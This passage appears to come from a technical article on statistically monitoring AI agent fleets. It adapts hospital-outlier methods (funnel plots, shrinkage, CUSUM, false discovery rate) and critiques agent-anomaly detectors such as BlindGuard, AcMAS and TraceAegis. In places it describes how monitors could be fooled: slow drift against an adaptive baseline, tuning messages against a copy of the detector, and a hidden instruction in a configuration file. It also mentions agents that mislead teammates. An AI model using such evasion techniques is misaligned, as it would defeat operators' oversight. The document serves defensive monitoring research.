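An agent that opens outside files in 5% of 4,000 tasks is well outside the multiplicative limit but inside the random-effects one. Random effects are the better choice if honest agents have lasting habits, since observing more tasks measures a habit more accurately but doesn't remove it. The multiplicative correction suits tasks that come in clumps. If one change to a shared library makes an agent open the same outside file in ten tasks in a row, those ten tasks provide little more information than one, so the agent's effective sample is smaller than its task count.

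Spiegelhalter and colleagues generally recommend random effects, because in real data the spread between hospitals often stops narrowing as hospitals get larger. They compared the corrections on deaths among emergency patients in 168 English hospital trusts in the third quarter of 2006. Mid Staffordshire, where investigators later found sustained excess deaths and serious failures of organization, was above the upper 99.8% limit with the random-effects correction but below it with the multiplicative one. A single hospital can't show which correction is better in general. The choice has also affected England's official hospital mortality indicator. Significance's *Stafford Hospital* reports that two ways of calculating the indicator's limits gave significantly different numbers of trusts with higher than expected mortality.

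*Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* (Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues, 2023) compares three methods on heart audits from England and Wales. The first assumes that all hospitals share one true death rate and then applies the multiplicative correction. The other two are random-effects models, the second of hospital totals and the third of individual patients. For 97,173 heart operations at 41 hospitals, φ was 4.39, so the hospitals' scores spread about 2.1 times as widely as expected by chance, which is similar to the spread of the fleet's scores.

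The three methods gave closely correlated scores but did not always flag the same hospitals. Together they flagged three of the 41 but agreed on only one, which had unusually low mortality. The only hospital flagged for high mortality was flagged by the first method alone. In a second audit, of 262,035 procedures to open blocked heart arteries at 88 hospitals, the methods together flagged seven hospitals and agreed on two. Whether a hospital or agent near the limit is flagged can therefore depend on the statistician's choice of model, so an operator should treat a score just inside the limit much like one just outside it.

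Pavlou and colleagues also suggest setting the tolerable variation in advance, from past data or expert judgment, and publishing it before the analysis. For the fleet, someone who knows the work would decide how much an agent's rate could reasonably vary because of honest habits. Misbehaving agents then couldn't widen the limits used to judge them, although an expert's guess may be less accurate than an estimate from the data.

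### Real differences inside the limits

A point inside the limits is compatible with average performance, but it may also be compatible with performance well above or below average, particularly when there are few cases. Bernard, Cottenet and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Hospital Outliers in Post-Pancreatectomy Care Using Funnel Plots from 2009–2018*, found no overdispersion in deaths after pancreatic surgery at 176 French hospitals, and credited the quality of their risk adjustment. But the median hospital performed only 5 to 7 of these operations a year, and about 5% of patients died. With so few deaths at each hospital, chance could easily hide real differences. The adjustment also included each hospital's type and number of operations, so it would have removed any differences in care associated with either.

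The clearest evidence comes from Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'*. Using 759,498 admissions to 88 Dutch intensive care units from 2013 to 2023, they compared each unit's yearly deaths with the number predicted from how ill its patients were. Of the 877 yearly results, 671 were inside the ordinary 95% limits and only 12 were outside the widest limits, which were the 99.8% limits with an allowance for overdispersion.

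The researchers then measured the differences among results inside the limits with the median odds ratio. For two equally ill patients who go to two randomly chosen units, the higher odds of death are divided by the lower, and the measure is the median of this ratio over many such pairs. It would be 1 if all units were the same. It was 1.126 for results inside the 95% limits, 1.205 for those inside the widest limits, and 1.212 for all results. About 12% of patients in the study died, and for a patient with that risk, a ratio of 1.126 means a risk of roughly 13.5% in the worse unit.

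Some units had more deaths than expected year after year without crossing the widest limits in any of them. The yearly plots missed the pattern because each covered only one year. Termorshuizen and colleagues caution that a persistently high death rate doesn't prove poor care, since their adjustment omits some important details, such as where in the brain a stroke occurred. They didn't investigate the causes. But the differences were too consistent to be chance, so units could differ without being flagged.

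The same thing can easily happen in the fleet. An agent that opens outside files in 3% of its tasks averages 12 a month and reaches the limit of 17 in about one month in ten. Over a year it opens them in about 144 tasks, compared with 96 for an agent at the 2% baseline. The standard deviation for a year is 9.7, so the annual score is about 4.9. An operator who kept only the monthly flags would see one or two borderline alarms and miss the strong evidence in the annual total that this agent differs from the baseline.

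### Reliability and shrinkage

The reliability of a score is the share of the variation between agents that reflects lasting differences instead of chance. In the random-effects model it is τ² / (τ² + p(1 − p) / n). For the overdispersed fleet, reliability is 0.23 for agents with 40 tasks, 0.75 for those with 400 and 0.97 for those with 4,000.

Low reliability causes mistakes even if nobody looks at extreme scores. *Physician Cost Profiling* (Adams, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2010) studied Massachusetts doctors using two years of claims from four health plans. The median reliability of the doctors' cost scores ranged from 0.05 in vascular surgery to 0.79 in gastroenterology and in ear, nose and throat medicine. For 59% of doctors, reliability was below 0.70, a common minimum. If an insurer labeled the cheapest quarter of doctors "lower cost", an estimated 22% of all doctors would get the wrong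 label. In vascular surgery the scores were nearly all noise, so patients using this label would have been choosing a surgeon almost at random.

High reliability means that an agent will probably have a similar score next month. This holds whether the score reflects a careful habit or a bad one, so high reliability isn't evidence of misbehavior.

Shrinkage corrects an agent's rate for luck by moving it toward the group's average. With less data, the rate is less reliable, so the operator moves it further. For example, suppose two agents each opened outside files in 5% of their tasks, in a fleet that averages 2%. For the agent with 400 tasks and a reliability of 0.75, the estimated rate is 2 + 0.75 × 3, or about 4.3%. For the agent with 40 tasks and a reliability of 0.23, it is 2 + 0.23 × 3, or about 2.7%.

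An unusually high or low month reflects some luck, so the next month is usually closer to average. This affected English hospitals after the government decided in 2004 to halve infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. Each trust's target depended on its number of cases in a single year. According to Spiegelhalter and colleagues, Taunton and Somerset had 37 cases in 2002–2003 but only 23 in the year that counted, so one lucky year gave it an unusually hard target. It then had 40, 41, 38 and 17 cases in successive years and missed its target in the first three. An operator who bases an agent's limit on one quiet month makes the same mistake, and can avoid it by using several months of data or a shrunken estimate.

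However, HQIP notes that models that use shrinkage produce fewer false positives but miss more true outliers. A new agent with a dozen tasks will have an estimate close to the fleet's average almost regardless of what it does, so that estimate shouldn't reassure the operator.

### Many measures and repeated looks

If honest agents differ only by chance, a 99.8% limit on one measure flags about 1 in 1,000 of them each month. A monitor that tracks 50 measures, such as tool calls, errors and cost, will therefore raise about 50 false flags a month for every 1,000 honest agents. If the measures are independent, each honest agent has a 45% chance of at least one false flag in a year.

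The oldest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false alarm probability by the number of comparisons. With one measure and 1,000 agents, the score needed to flag an agent would rise from 3.09 to about 4.75. That limits the chance of any false alarm across the fleet to about 0.1%, but HQIP considers the correction too strict because it misses too many real outliers.

Controlling the false discovery rate, as researchers did with New York police officers, is less drastic. In the usual procedure, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, the operator calculates how probable each score would be by chance and ranks the agents from least to most probable. To keep false discoveries to about 10% of the flags when there are 1,000 agents, the first probability must be at most 0.0001, the second at most 0.0002, the tenth at most 0.001, and so on. The operator finds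 the last agent that meets its limit, then flags it and every agent ranked before it. If ten agents have probabilities below 0.001, the operator flags all ten, because chance would have produced only about one.

Making no correction for the number of agents compared suits a fleet poorly, because one team investigates all the flags and every false alarm takes time from real cases. HQIP raises the option for hospitals, where it is reasonable to argue that the number of others compared that day shouldn't matter if the comparison affects only the hospital concerned. Anyone who reads a list of flags also needs to know how many to expect from chance. HealthGrades, a company that rates American hospitals, gave one star to those significantly worse than expected and five to those significantly better. It set the limits so that chance alone would put 5% of hospitals in each category. It reported 10%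 to 15% in each, so Spiegelhalter and colleagues estimate that between a third and a half of the labels were false.

England's health regulator had far more results to watch, nearly 200,000 series from about 1,200 measures in each of 160 trusts. Spiegelhalter and colleagues, several of whom worked on the system, preferred false discovery control in principle. But its limits change whenever the data change, which is hard to explain to a hospital. Keeping false positives below 10% usually led to a probability limit near 0.001, so the regulator fixed the limit there. An operator could do the same, but would have to check the limit again after adding agents or measures.

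### Adding up evidence over time

Unlike monthly limits, sequential tests use data from earlier months. They also account for the added risk of a false alarm when the data are checked repeatedly. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, compares two hypotheses as results come in. For example, the hypotheses might be that an agent has the same odds as its peers of opening an outside file, or that it has twice those odds. After each task, the operator calculates the ratio of the outcome's probabilities under the two hypotheses and adds its logarithm to a running total.

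In the risk-adjusted version, each task has its own expected probability p of an outside file, and the alternative hypothesis is that the odds are doubled. A task with an outside file adds ln(2 / (1 + p)) to the total, and a task without one subtracts ln(1 + p). For debugging tasks, where p is 4.5%, these amounts are 0.65 and 0.044. To hold false alarms to about 0.1% and missed cases to about 10%, the operator flags the agent if the total reaches 6.8 and accepts that it is behaving normally if the total falls to −2.3.

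Accumulating evidence doesn't make up for a bad comparison group. Agent A's 20 tasks with outside files and 380 without bring its total to −3.7, so the test ends in A's favor. If the test had used the fleet's 2% as the expected probability for every task, the total would have been 5.9, close to the limit for a flag.

If a test keeps running after an agent has passed, the agent's total keeps falling while it behaves normally, which delays detection if it later misbehaves. An agent that behaves normally for a year, opening outside files in 8 tasks a month, ends with a total of about −28. If an outsider then takes it over and it starts opening them in 20 tasks a month, the total takes about six months to climb to 6.8. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test avoids this delay by never letting the total fall below zero, so the total would reach 6.8 in the second month after the takeover.

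The version that Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe for hospitals adds 2(z − 1) to a running total for each period's score z. It raises an alert when the total reaches 3 and an alarm when it reaches 5. An agent that opens outside files in 13 tasks every month scores 1.8 against the fleet, far below a monthly limit of 3. But each month adds about 1.6 to its total, which triggers an alert in the second month and an alarm in the fourth. A single monthly score of 2.5 also triggers an alert. About 6 in 1,000 honest agents score that high by chance, so the alert threshold is too sensitive for a large fleet.

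Sequential tests also accumulate differences that have innocent causes. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, killed more than 200 patients between 1975 and 1998, and the police caught him only because he forged a will badly. A later analysis showed that a risk-adjusted CUSUM could have exposed the deaths earlier if anyone had collected the data. But in a pilot with only rudimentary risk adjustment, many other doctors also appeared to have raised death rates, for innocent reasons such as looking after elderly people in care homes.

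An operator can reduce this problem by testing each agent against the highest tolerable level instead of the average. Spiegelhalter and colleagues suggest setting this level 2τ above the average, where τ is the standard deviation of the honest variation. In the overdispersed fleet this is about 3.5 on the original score, so a habitual checker whose scores are around 1.8 will rarely be flagged. A second CUSUM can compare each agent with its own past to catch a sudden change in an agent that remains below the tolerable level.

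## How current detectors score an agent's deviation

The limits discussed so far apply to a score based only on the number of tasks in which an agent opens outside files. That score would miss an agent that opens outside files in an ordinary number of tasks but gives its colleagues false information. Detectors published in 2025 and 2026 therefore use more of the trajectory. Some compare what agents write, some compare values inside the model as it runs, and others compare the order of tool calls. They also define "normal" differently, for example by using the agent's current teammates or runs that someone has already judged good.

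### Similarity to the rest of the team

*BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies teams of agents that answer a question together. Each agent writes an answer, then revises it over several rounds after reading the answers of the agents it is linked to. An attacker who controls a few agents can use them to mislead the rest. G-Safeguard, an earlier detector, learns to recognize attacker-controlled agents from labeled examples of attacks. Operators seldom have many labeled examples, so BlindGuard trains only on teams in which every agent behaved well.

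The input is the text of each agent's answer. The language model Sentence-BERT turns this text into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. BlindGuard joins the agent's vector to the average vector of its neighbors and the average vector of the whole team, and a small neural network condenses the three into one vector.

BlindGuard trains this network without real attacks by corrupting the vectors of some normal agents. It adds a random vector, 0.8 times as long, to each of these. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. With hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the original, so the corrupted vector has a cosine similarity to the original of about 1 / √(1 + 0.8²), or 0.78. Training pulls the normal agents' vectors together and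 pushes the corrupted ones away from them.

Once trained, BlindGuard gives agent i the score

s(i) = −(1/N) × Σ sim(i, j)

where N is the number of agents and sim(i, j) is the cosine similarity between the final vectors of agents i and j. The sum covers the whole team, including agent i. A higher score means that the agent is less like its team.

Suppose four agents must decide whether the company's rules let them delete a customer's records. P, Q and R have read an old copy of the rules and say yes. S has found the current version and correctly says no. Their final vectors, simplified to two dimensions, might be these:

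| Agent | Answer | Vector | Average similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Yes (wrong) | (1, 0) | (1 + 0.96 + 0.96 + 0) / 4 = 0.73 | −0.73 |
| Q | Yes (wrong) | (0.96, 0.28) | (0.96 + 1 + 0.84 + 0.28) / 4 = 0.77 | −0.77 |
| R | Yes (wrong) | (0.96, −0.28) | (0.96 + 0.84 + 1 − 0.28) / 4 = 0.63 | −0.63 |
| S | No (right) | (0, 1) | (0 + 0.28 − 0.28 + 1) / 4 = 0.25 | −0.25 |

S has by far the highest score, so BlindGuard would flag the only agent with the right answer. (Each agent's similarity to itself is 1, which lowers all four scores by 0.25 without changing their order.) If P, Q and R were right and S wrong, the same vectors would give the same scores, because the formula doesn't depend on what the rules allow.

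Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard mainly on agents running GPT-4o-mini. They gave some agents malicious instructions, false memories or manipulated tool results, and linked the agents in each team in one of four patterns. They measured detection mainly by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacker gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest agent. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. BlindGuard's AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.94 across 24 settings, averaging 0.79. It exceeded 0.8 in only 11 of them, while G-Safeguard never fell below 0.93. Miao and colleagues nonetheless describe BlindGuard as comparable to G-Safeguard in most cases, with values above 0.8.

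G-Safeguard did worse on attacks it hadn't been trained on. When it was trained on malicious instructions and tested on false memories, it scored 0.60 to 0.64, while BlindGuard scored 0.73 to 0.79. This is good evidence that looking for deviation helps against unfamiliar attacks.

BlindGuard's training made little difference in four of eight settings. When the researchers applied the same formula to plain Sentence-BERT vectors, the AUROC was within 0.03 of BlindGuard's in those four settings and higher in one of them. Training helped greatly in two others, raising the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.86 and from 0.68 to 0.80.

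The tests also gave BlindGuard the number of compromised agents, which an operator wouldn't know. Exactly three agents were compromised in each test, and BlindGuard always flagged the three with the highest scores. This rule flags three agents even when all of them are honest. The researchers also tried flagging every agent whose score exceeded a fixed limit, which doesn't require knowing the number of attackers. Attacks then succeeded about as often as before, or slightly less often, in five of eight settings, and noticeably more often in the other three, for example 15% of the time instead of 9%.

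The method assumes that honest agents working on the same question produce similar text, but the researchers' analysis of BlindGuard's errors suggests that they don't always. One question was how likely it was that a student called Marcus would have to hand in his homework. BlindGuard could flag honest agents for using an unusual format or adding an assumption, such as a 50% chance that a substitute teacher would collect the homework. Some attackers escaped detection by staying on topic and raising plausible doubts, for instance by saying that a teacher's mood matters.

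### Distance from normal internal activity

A manipulated agent may still write ordinary-looking text, so the AcMAS detector from *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text. It takes them from the model's last layer at the end of an agent's answer. The operator must be able to read these numbers, which is possible with a model with open weights but generally not with one that a company offers only over the internet.

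"Normal" comes from about 100 benign runs. AcMAS scales each run's activation vector to length 1 and averages them to get a reference vector μ. It then calculates an agent's distance from normal as

δ = 1 − (h / |h|) · μ

where h is the agent's activation vector and |h| is its length. Xu and colleagues call this the cosine distance. If the product of the scaled vector and μ is 0.95, the distance is 0.05. If the product is 0.85, the distance is 0.15, which is above the usual limit of 0.12, and AcMAS flags the agent.

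When a team works in rounds, AcMAS also updates μ after each round, keeping 70% of the old value and taking 30% from agents it didn't flag. Because this baseline adapts, an attacker who changes an agent slowly enough might shift it toward the agent's new behavior. Xu and colleagues leave such gradual attacks to future work. In their tests, removing the updates lowered the detection F1 score from 0.95 to 0.87.

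F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. The fleet's monitor, with a recall of 80% and a precision of 29%, would have an F1 of 0.42. AcMAS averaged 0.94 in synchronous teams, where the agents act in fixed rounds, compared with a reported 0.72 for detectors that model the team as a graph of who talks to whom. In asynchronous teams, where each agent starts when its task is ready, AcMAS scored 0.93 and the graph-based detectors scored 0.38.

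The two figures cover different detectors. The 0.72 for synchronous teams is roughly the average for G-Safeguard alone, while the 0.38 for asynchronous teams matches the average of G-Safeguard (0.43) and BlindGuard (0.33). Averaging both detectors in both cases gives a smaller decline, from 0.64 to 0.38. AcMAS still scores far higher.

These tests are also a rare independent check of BlindGuard. Its AUROC was about 0.80 in synchronous teams, close to the 0.79 in its developers' own tests. In asynchronous teams it fell to about 0.52, hardly better than guessing. Operators should therefore be wary of using it where agents don't work in rounds, as in the fleet.

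One reason to doubt that AcMAS would do as well outside these tests is that it needs labeled attacks. The researchers built the initial reference vector from benign runs alone, but they chose the limit that gave the best F1 on agents they knew to be honest or compromised. The best limit was between 0.10 and 0.14 for all five kinds of test, so an operator could perhaps reuse it for similar attacks.

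Second, AcMAS may partly be detecting how the experimenters set up the attackers. In Xu and colleagues' example of false memories, the attackers, unlike the honest agents, get extra passages of text and directions to answer from them and then convince the other agents. The activations at the end of an answer summarize everything the model has read, including those directions, so a large distance could result from the unusual instructions as well as from the false information. One way to separate the two would be to give some honest agents accurate passages and the same directions.

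Another experiment makes this concern more serious. The researchers took the reference vector from agents answering commonsense questions and applied it to agents using tools, and AcMAS flagged every honest agent. It still did so after they added 100 honest runs of the new task to the 100 old ones. Adding 200 lowered the false positive rate to 16%, and adding 300 lowered it to 7%. Discarding the old runs and starting again takes only 50 to 100 new ones. So the distance depends heavily on the kind of work, and a reference vector from summarizing agents would probably be useless for agent A.

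That experiment also shows how misleading an F1 score can be. AcMAS had an F1 of 0.49 while it was flagging every agent. Any detector that does this gets the same score when about a third of the agents are attackers, a proportion few operators have in their fleets.

### Distance from successful runs

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, also measure activations, but to detect failed tasks. Their agents handled simulated airline and shop customers, and a run succeeded if it left the company's database in the right state. An agent could fail without any error message, for example by politely ending the conversation without finishing the task.

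The baseline comes only from trusted runs, which here means successful ones. Just before each step, the monitor reads the agent's activations and calculates

z = √((1/d) × Σ ((hₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²)

where hₖ is one of d activations, and μₖ and σₖ are its average and standard deviation in the trusted runs. In effect, this calculates a deviation score like agent A's for each activation and combines them into one typical size. If there were only four activations, lying 1, −1, 3 and 1 standard deviations from their averages, z would be √((1 + 1 + 9 + 1) / 4), or 1.7. The model in the main test has 4,096.

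A run's score is the largest z of any of its steps. The monitor flags the run if its score is higher than those of 90% of trusted runs, which sets the false positive rate at about 10% without labeled failures.

Taking the largest value gives longer runs more chances to look strange. If each step of an ordinary run has an independent 5% chance of exceeding a limit, a 5-step run has a 23% chance of exceeding it at least once, and a 20-step run has a 64% chance. Failed runs in these tests tended to be longer, so part of the score might have come from length alone. Naagarajan and Streif checked this by comparing their monitor with much simpler ones on the same 660 runs, of which 64 had succeeded.

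| What the monitor measures | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance of activations from successful runs | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Repeated tool calls and text | 0.670 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Sequences of tools not found in successful runs | 0.619 |
| Distance of the agent's text from successful runs | 0.551 |
| Another AI model's opinion of whether the run failed | 0.433 |

The activation score has an AUROC of 0.787 (95% CI 0.708 to 0.857), meaning it ranks a failed run above a successful one in about 79% of pairs. Counting steps gives an AUROC of 0.716 (95% CI 0.652 to 0.777). The intervals overlap, so it is uncertain how much reading the activations adds. When the researchers removed the part of the activation score that transcript length could predict, the AUROC fell to 0.679.

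Reading activations scored only slightly higher than counting steps for airline customers (0.783 against 0.769), but much higher for shop customers (0.794 against 0.585). An operator can't know which case applies without trying both methods on the fleet's own runs.

Comparing the agent's text with successful runs gave an AUROC of 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer, but only 0.547, close to chance, in the main test, where a different model played the customer. The AUROC for activations rose slightly, from 0.781 to 0.810. The monitored agent used the same model in both sets of runs. A monitor that reads text may therefore work well with one group of users and fail with another.

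Activations also tolerated a badly chosen baseline better than text did. When failures made up as much as 30% of the supposedly trusted runs, the AUROC for activations barely changed, while for text it fell from 0.857 to 0.753. Naagarajan and Streif's explanation is that most steps in a failed run are normal, so including failed runs hardly changes an average over steps. This tolerance would help an operator who can't check every run that goes into the baseline.

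But a failed run is not necessarily misbehavior. In only 66 of the 596 failed runs did the agent do something that made the customer's goal unreachable. In the others it stopped too early, often by passing the customer to a human. Passing the customer on may count as a failure in this test, but security agencies recommend it when an agent is uncertain. The AUROC also fell to 0.624 when the researchers looked only at failures in which no tool had reported an error.

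The reverse problem is worse for security, because a run in which the agent misbehaved still counts as successful if the database ends up correct. The assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list got its user the desired class, so a monitor that classified runs by their results could have treated that run as an example of normal behavior. Anyone who adapts this method to detect misbehavior needs trusted runs in which someone has checked the agent's methods as well as the results.

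### Familiar sequences of tool calls

A detector can also look only at what the agent does, not at how it thinks or writes. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses the order, inputs and results of the tool calls in a run, all of which a gateway between the agent and its tools can record. It classes a run as abnormal if the order of the calls is unfamiliar, or if the order is familiar but the content doesn't fit it. It doesn't produce a deviation score.

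One of the agents used to test TraceAegis directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up keywords for the patient's symptoms, uses a tool to recommend departments, and then gets a checklist from each one. For a patient with ankle pain and anxiety, the agent may contact either orthopedics or psychiatry first. TraceAegis has to learn that either order is fine but that contacting a department before looking up the symptoms is not.

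TraceAegis gives each tool a level, starting from the earliest position at which the tool appears in past runs. The keyword tool is at level 1 and the recommendation tool at level 2. Orthopedics comes third in some runs and psychiatry in others, so both are at level 3. TraceAegis then splits each run into shorter sequences with only one tool from each level, here keywords–recommendation–orthopedics and keywords–recommendation–psychiatry. The 18 departments form 306 ordered pairs, but the detector can accept all of them with only 18 short sequences from past runs.

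Next, a language model writes rules about when each sequence is appropriate. If past patients with knee pain and arm pain both went to orthopedics, the rule for that department will include both symptoms. When a new run arrives, TraceAegis first checks whether its sequences have appeared in past runs. If so, a language model checks whether the details fit the rules. A run that sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry passes the first check but fails the second.

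Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the hospital agent and on one that handles purchase requests. Using the language model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis had an F1 of 0.965 on the hospital agent and 0.932 on the purchasing agent, compared with 0.850 and 0.842 for DeepSeek-V3 alone. In the purchasing test, TraceAegis caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences, but only 130 of the 150 runs with a familiar sequence and the wrong content. With the smaller Gemma 3 27B it caught 64 of those 150 runs, so the second check depends heavily on the quality of the language model.

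The published precision, recall and accuracy fit a test with about 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each agent. If so, TraceAegis flagged about 10 of the 300 normal hospital runs and 21 of the 300 normal purchasing runs. These false positive rates of 3% and 7% are respectable, but both agents follow a fixed workflow, and software agents such as A probably vary more in how they do the same task.

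A trial closer to real use, at a technology company, involved an agent that looked for security flaws in software in the same five stages each time. Testers planted 140 anomalies in the order of its steps, and TraceAegis detected 132. In one attack, a hidden instruction in a configuration file made the agent write its report before checking its findings. No single step was forbidden, so a monitor that checked each step separately could easily have missed the change. Liu and colleagues don't report how many normal runs TraceAegis flagged in this trial.

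The method assumes that past runs contain nearly all the acceptable sequences and no bad ones. If no earlier agent stopped to ask a person before deleting records, the first to do so would fail the check. Because new runs can add relationships between tools but never remove them, a bad sequence in the past runs stays acceptable until someone rebuilds the model. TraceAegis also ignores how often something happens, so if each of agent A's 20 tasks followed a familiar sequence for a familiar reason, all 20 would pass.

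Unfamiliar sequences may also be less common in real failures than in planted ones. For example, an agent that stops halfway through a familiar procedure produces no new sequence. In Naagarajan and Streif's comparison, the monitor that looked for new sequences of tools had an AUROC of 0.619. It was much simpler than TraceAegis, but its score is still a reason for caution about relying on unfamiliar sequences.

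### Statistical screening before a reasoning model

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a three-layer system that would cost less than having a capable AI model read every trajectory. Statistical and small machine learning models scan all the sessions and pick out unusual ones. A reasoning model then evaluates those sessions and writes an explanation of its verdict. The last layer examines individual tool calls, including their inputs and the history of those inputs.

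The product was in private preview in September, when Pogorelec (2026) reported on it in *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*. Pogorelec gives the example of a user who asks an inventory lookup agent to show 100 items at a time. The agent calls the same tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the entire catalog. There may be no errors or clear violations, but the pattern is unusual enough for a closer look. The user may be copying the catalog for a competitor or doing an ordinary stock check.

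This design is useful because the first layer only selects sessions for review. The reasoning model can then take into account the agent's role and instructions, which a deviation score leaves out. In the fleet, the first layer might flag 28 agents, including 8 of the 10 misbehaving ones. If the reasoning model confirms 7 of those 8 and clears 16 of the 20 honest agents flagged, the operator has 11 cases to investigate instead of 28.

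But the two misbehaving agents that the first layer missed never reach the reasoning model. With these numbers, recall for the whole system is 0.8 × 7/8, or 70%, and it can't exceed 80% unless the first layer improves. An operator can estimate how much misbehavior the first layer misses by sending the reasoning model a random sample of the sessions it did not flag.

The reasoning model may also be wrong. In Naagarajan and Streif's test, the AI model that judged whole transcripts called 99% of the runs failures. Its task was unusually hard because it had no access to the database that determined success. DeepSeek-V3 had an easier task in the hospital test, but on its own it missed 67 of the 300 abnormal runs. It missed 11 when TraceAegis gave it rules drawn from past runs. A reviewer evidently does better with a specific standard than with a general request to find something suspicious.

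Google Cloud's overview gives no formula, recall or false positive rate for the statistical layer, and it doesn't specify whether that layer compares an agent with its peers or with its own past. The design is sensible, but there is no public evidence yet of how well it works. The analysis happens after the agent has acted, to avoid slowing it down, so it can reveal that an agent has deleted records but can't prevent the deletion.

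### How good the evidence is

The high scores for BlindGuard, AcMAS and TraceAegis all come from tests on abnormal behavior that the experimenters created. They planted attacks because confirmed cases of misbehaving agents are scarce, and because planting makes it certain which agents are compromised. But the experimenters also determine, perhaps unintentionally, how different a compromised agent looks. AcMAS separated honest agents from planted attackers with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Naagarajan and Streif, whose agents failed without planted attacks, got 0.79 from a similar measurement. The tasks and targets were different, so planting may not explain the whole gap. Still, an operator should expect results closer to the lower figure until someone tests these detectors on misbehavior that wasn't planted.

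Detectors may also face attackers who know how they work. As a first test, Miao and colleagues told compromised agents to imitate the reasoning behind the correct answer. BlindGuard's AUROC stayed between 0.76 and 0.84, which is encouraging, but they describe the attack as simple. An attacker with a copy of the detector could try many versions of a message and send the one with the lowest score.

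The studies provide even less evidence about honest agents that are unusual. In most of these tests, the normal agents came from the same tasks and set-up as the baseline, so a low false positive rate mainly shows that the detector accepts agents like those in the baseline. Miao and colleagues ran BlindGuard on teams without attackers, but they reported only that the final answers were about as accurate as before. A team can reach the right answer even if the detector has flagged several honest members. The clearest test of honest agents doing something different was the change of task in the AcMAS study, where the detector at first flagged every one of them.

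These studies also mostly used small or older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, on short tasks. Agents that work for hours will produce much longer trajectories, which could increase the effect of length. Operators who try one of these detectors should also test a step count and a plain text comparison, because both take little compute and sometimes do nearly as well.

Testing how often a detector flags honest but unusual agents would also be fairly easy. The operator could instruct 50 agents to work in an approved but uncommon way, such as asking a person before every deletion, and plant an attack in another 50. If the detector flags 45 of the attacked agents and only 3 of the unusual honest ones, it is detecting something specific to attacks, but if it flags 45 and 40, it is mostly detecting that an agent is different.

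## How often a flag means misbehavior

In its hospital test, where half the runs were abnormal, TraceAegis caught 289 of about 300 abnormal runs and flagged about 10 of 300 normal ones, so about 97% of its flags were correct. If it worked equally well on 1,000 runs of which only 2 were abnormal, it would raise about 2 correct flags and 33 false ones, so only about 5% of its flags would be correct. To estimate how likely a flag is to be correct, an operator therefore needs the base rate of abnormal runs as well as the detector's test results.

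### Calculating precision

Call the base rate π, the recall r and the false positive rate f. A fraction π of the agents misbehave, and the monitor flags a fraction r of them. The remaining 1 − π are honest, and the monitor flags a fraction f of those. Precision is the misbehaving agents' share of all flags:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose 2 of the fleet's 1,000 agents are misbehaving, and the monitor has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 1%. On average it flags 1.2 of the 2 misbehaving agents and 10 of the 998 honest ones, so about 11% of its flags are correct.

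The same calculation is simpler in odds:

odds that a flagged agent is misbehaving = π / (1 − π) × r / f

Here π / (1 − π) is the prior odds, the odds that an agent is misbehaving before the monitor has flagged anyone. The likelihood ratio, r / f, is how many times as often the monitor flags a misbehaving agent as an honest one. In the fleet, the prior odds are 2 to 998, or 1 to 499, and the likelihood ratio is 60. Multiplying them gives odds of 60 to 499, which is again a probability of about 11%.

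A flagged agent is therefore about 50 times more likely to be misbehaving than a random one, so it makes sense to investigate the 11 flagged agents first. But an operator who switched off every flagged agent would switch off about eight honest agents for each misbehaving one.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to computer security. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging an alarm only by the accuracy of the test that raised it. Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers write a million log records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. If a detector catches all 20 and raises a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 of the other records, a third of its alarms are false. If the false alarm rate is 1 in 1,000, about 98% are false.

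Recall affects precision much less than the false positive rate does. In Axelsson's example, cutting recall from 100% to 70% lowers precision only from 66% to 58%. Raising the fleet monitor's recall from 60% to 100% would raise its precision from 11% to 17%, while cutting its false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise precision to 55%. Axelsson found published results for only two detectors that looked for unusual behavior instead of known attacks, and both had false positive rates at least ten times what the office needed.

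Axelsson also cited research on settings such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most operators stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false. Nobody had run such experiments in computer security, but a monitor with a precision of 11% is well past that point, since 89% of its alarms are false.

The false positive rate must be measured on real honest agents rather than calculated from a formula for chance. Agent A opened outside files in 20 tasks, which under the fleet-wide baseline happens by luck about once in 4,700 months. Suppose one of the two misbehaving agents also reaches 20. If honest agents reached 20 only by luck, about 0.2 of them would do so in a month, and the probability that an agent with that count is misbehaving would be about 82%. But about 33 of the 100 debugging agents reach 20 in an ordinary month while working honestly. Including them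 lowers the probability to 1 in 34, or 3%.

### Adding a second review

Suppose someone then reviews each flagged agent's trajectory with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the monitor's, the odds become 60 × 9 to 499, or 540 to 499, and precision rises to about 52%. The reviewer confirms about two of the 11 flagged agents, and one of those two is honest.

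| Share of agents misbehaving | Precision of the monitor alone | Precision after an independent review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 5% |
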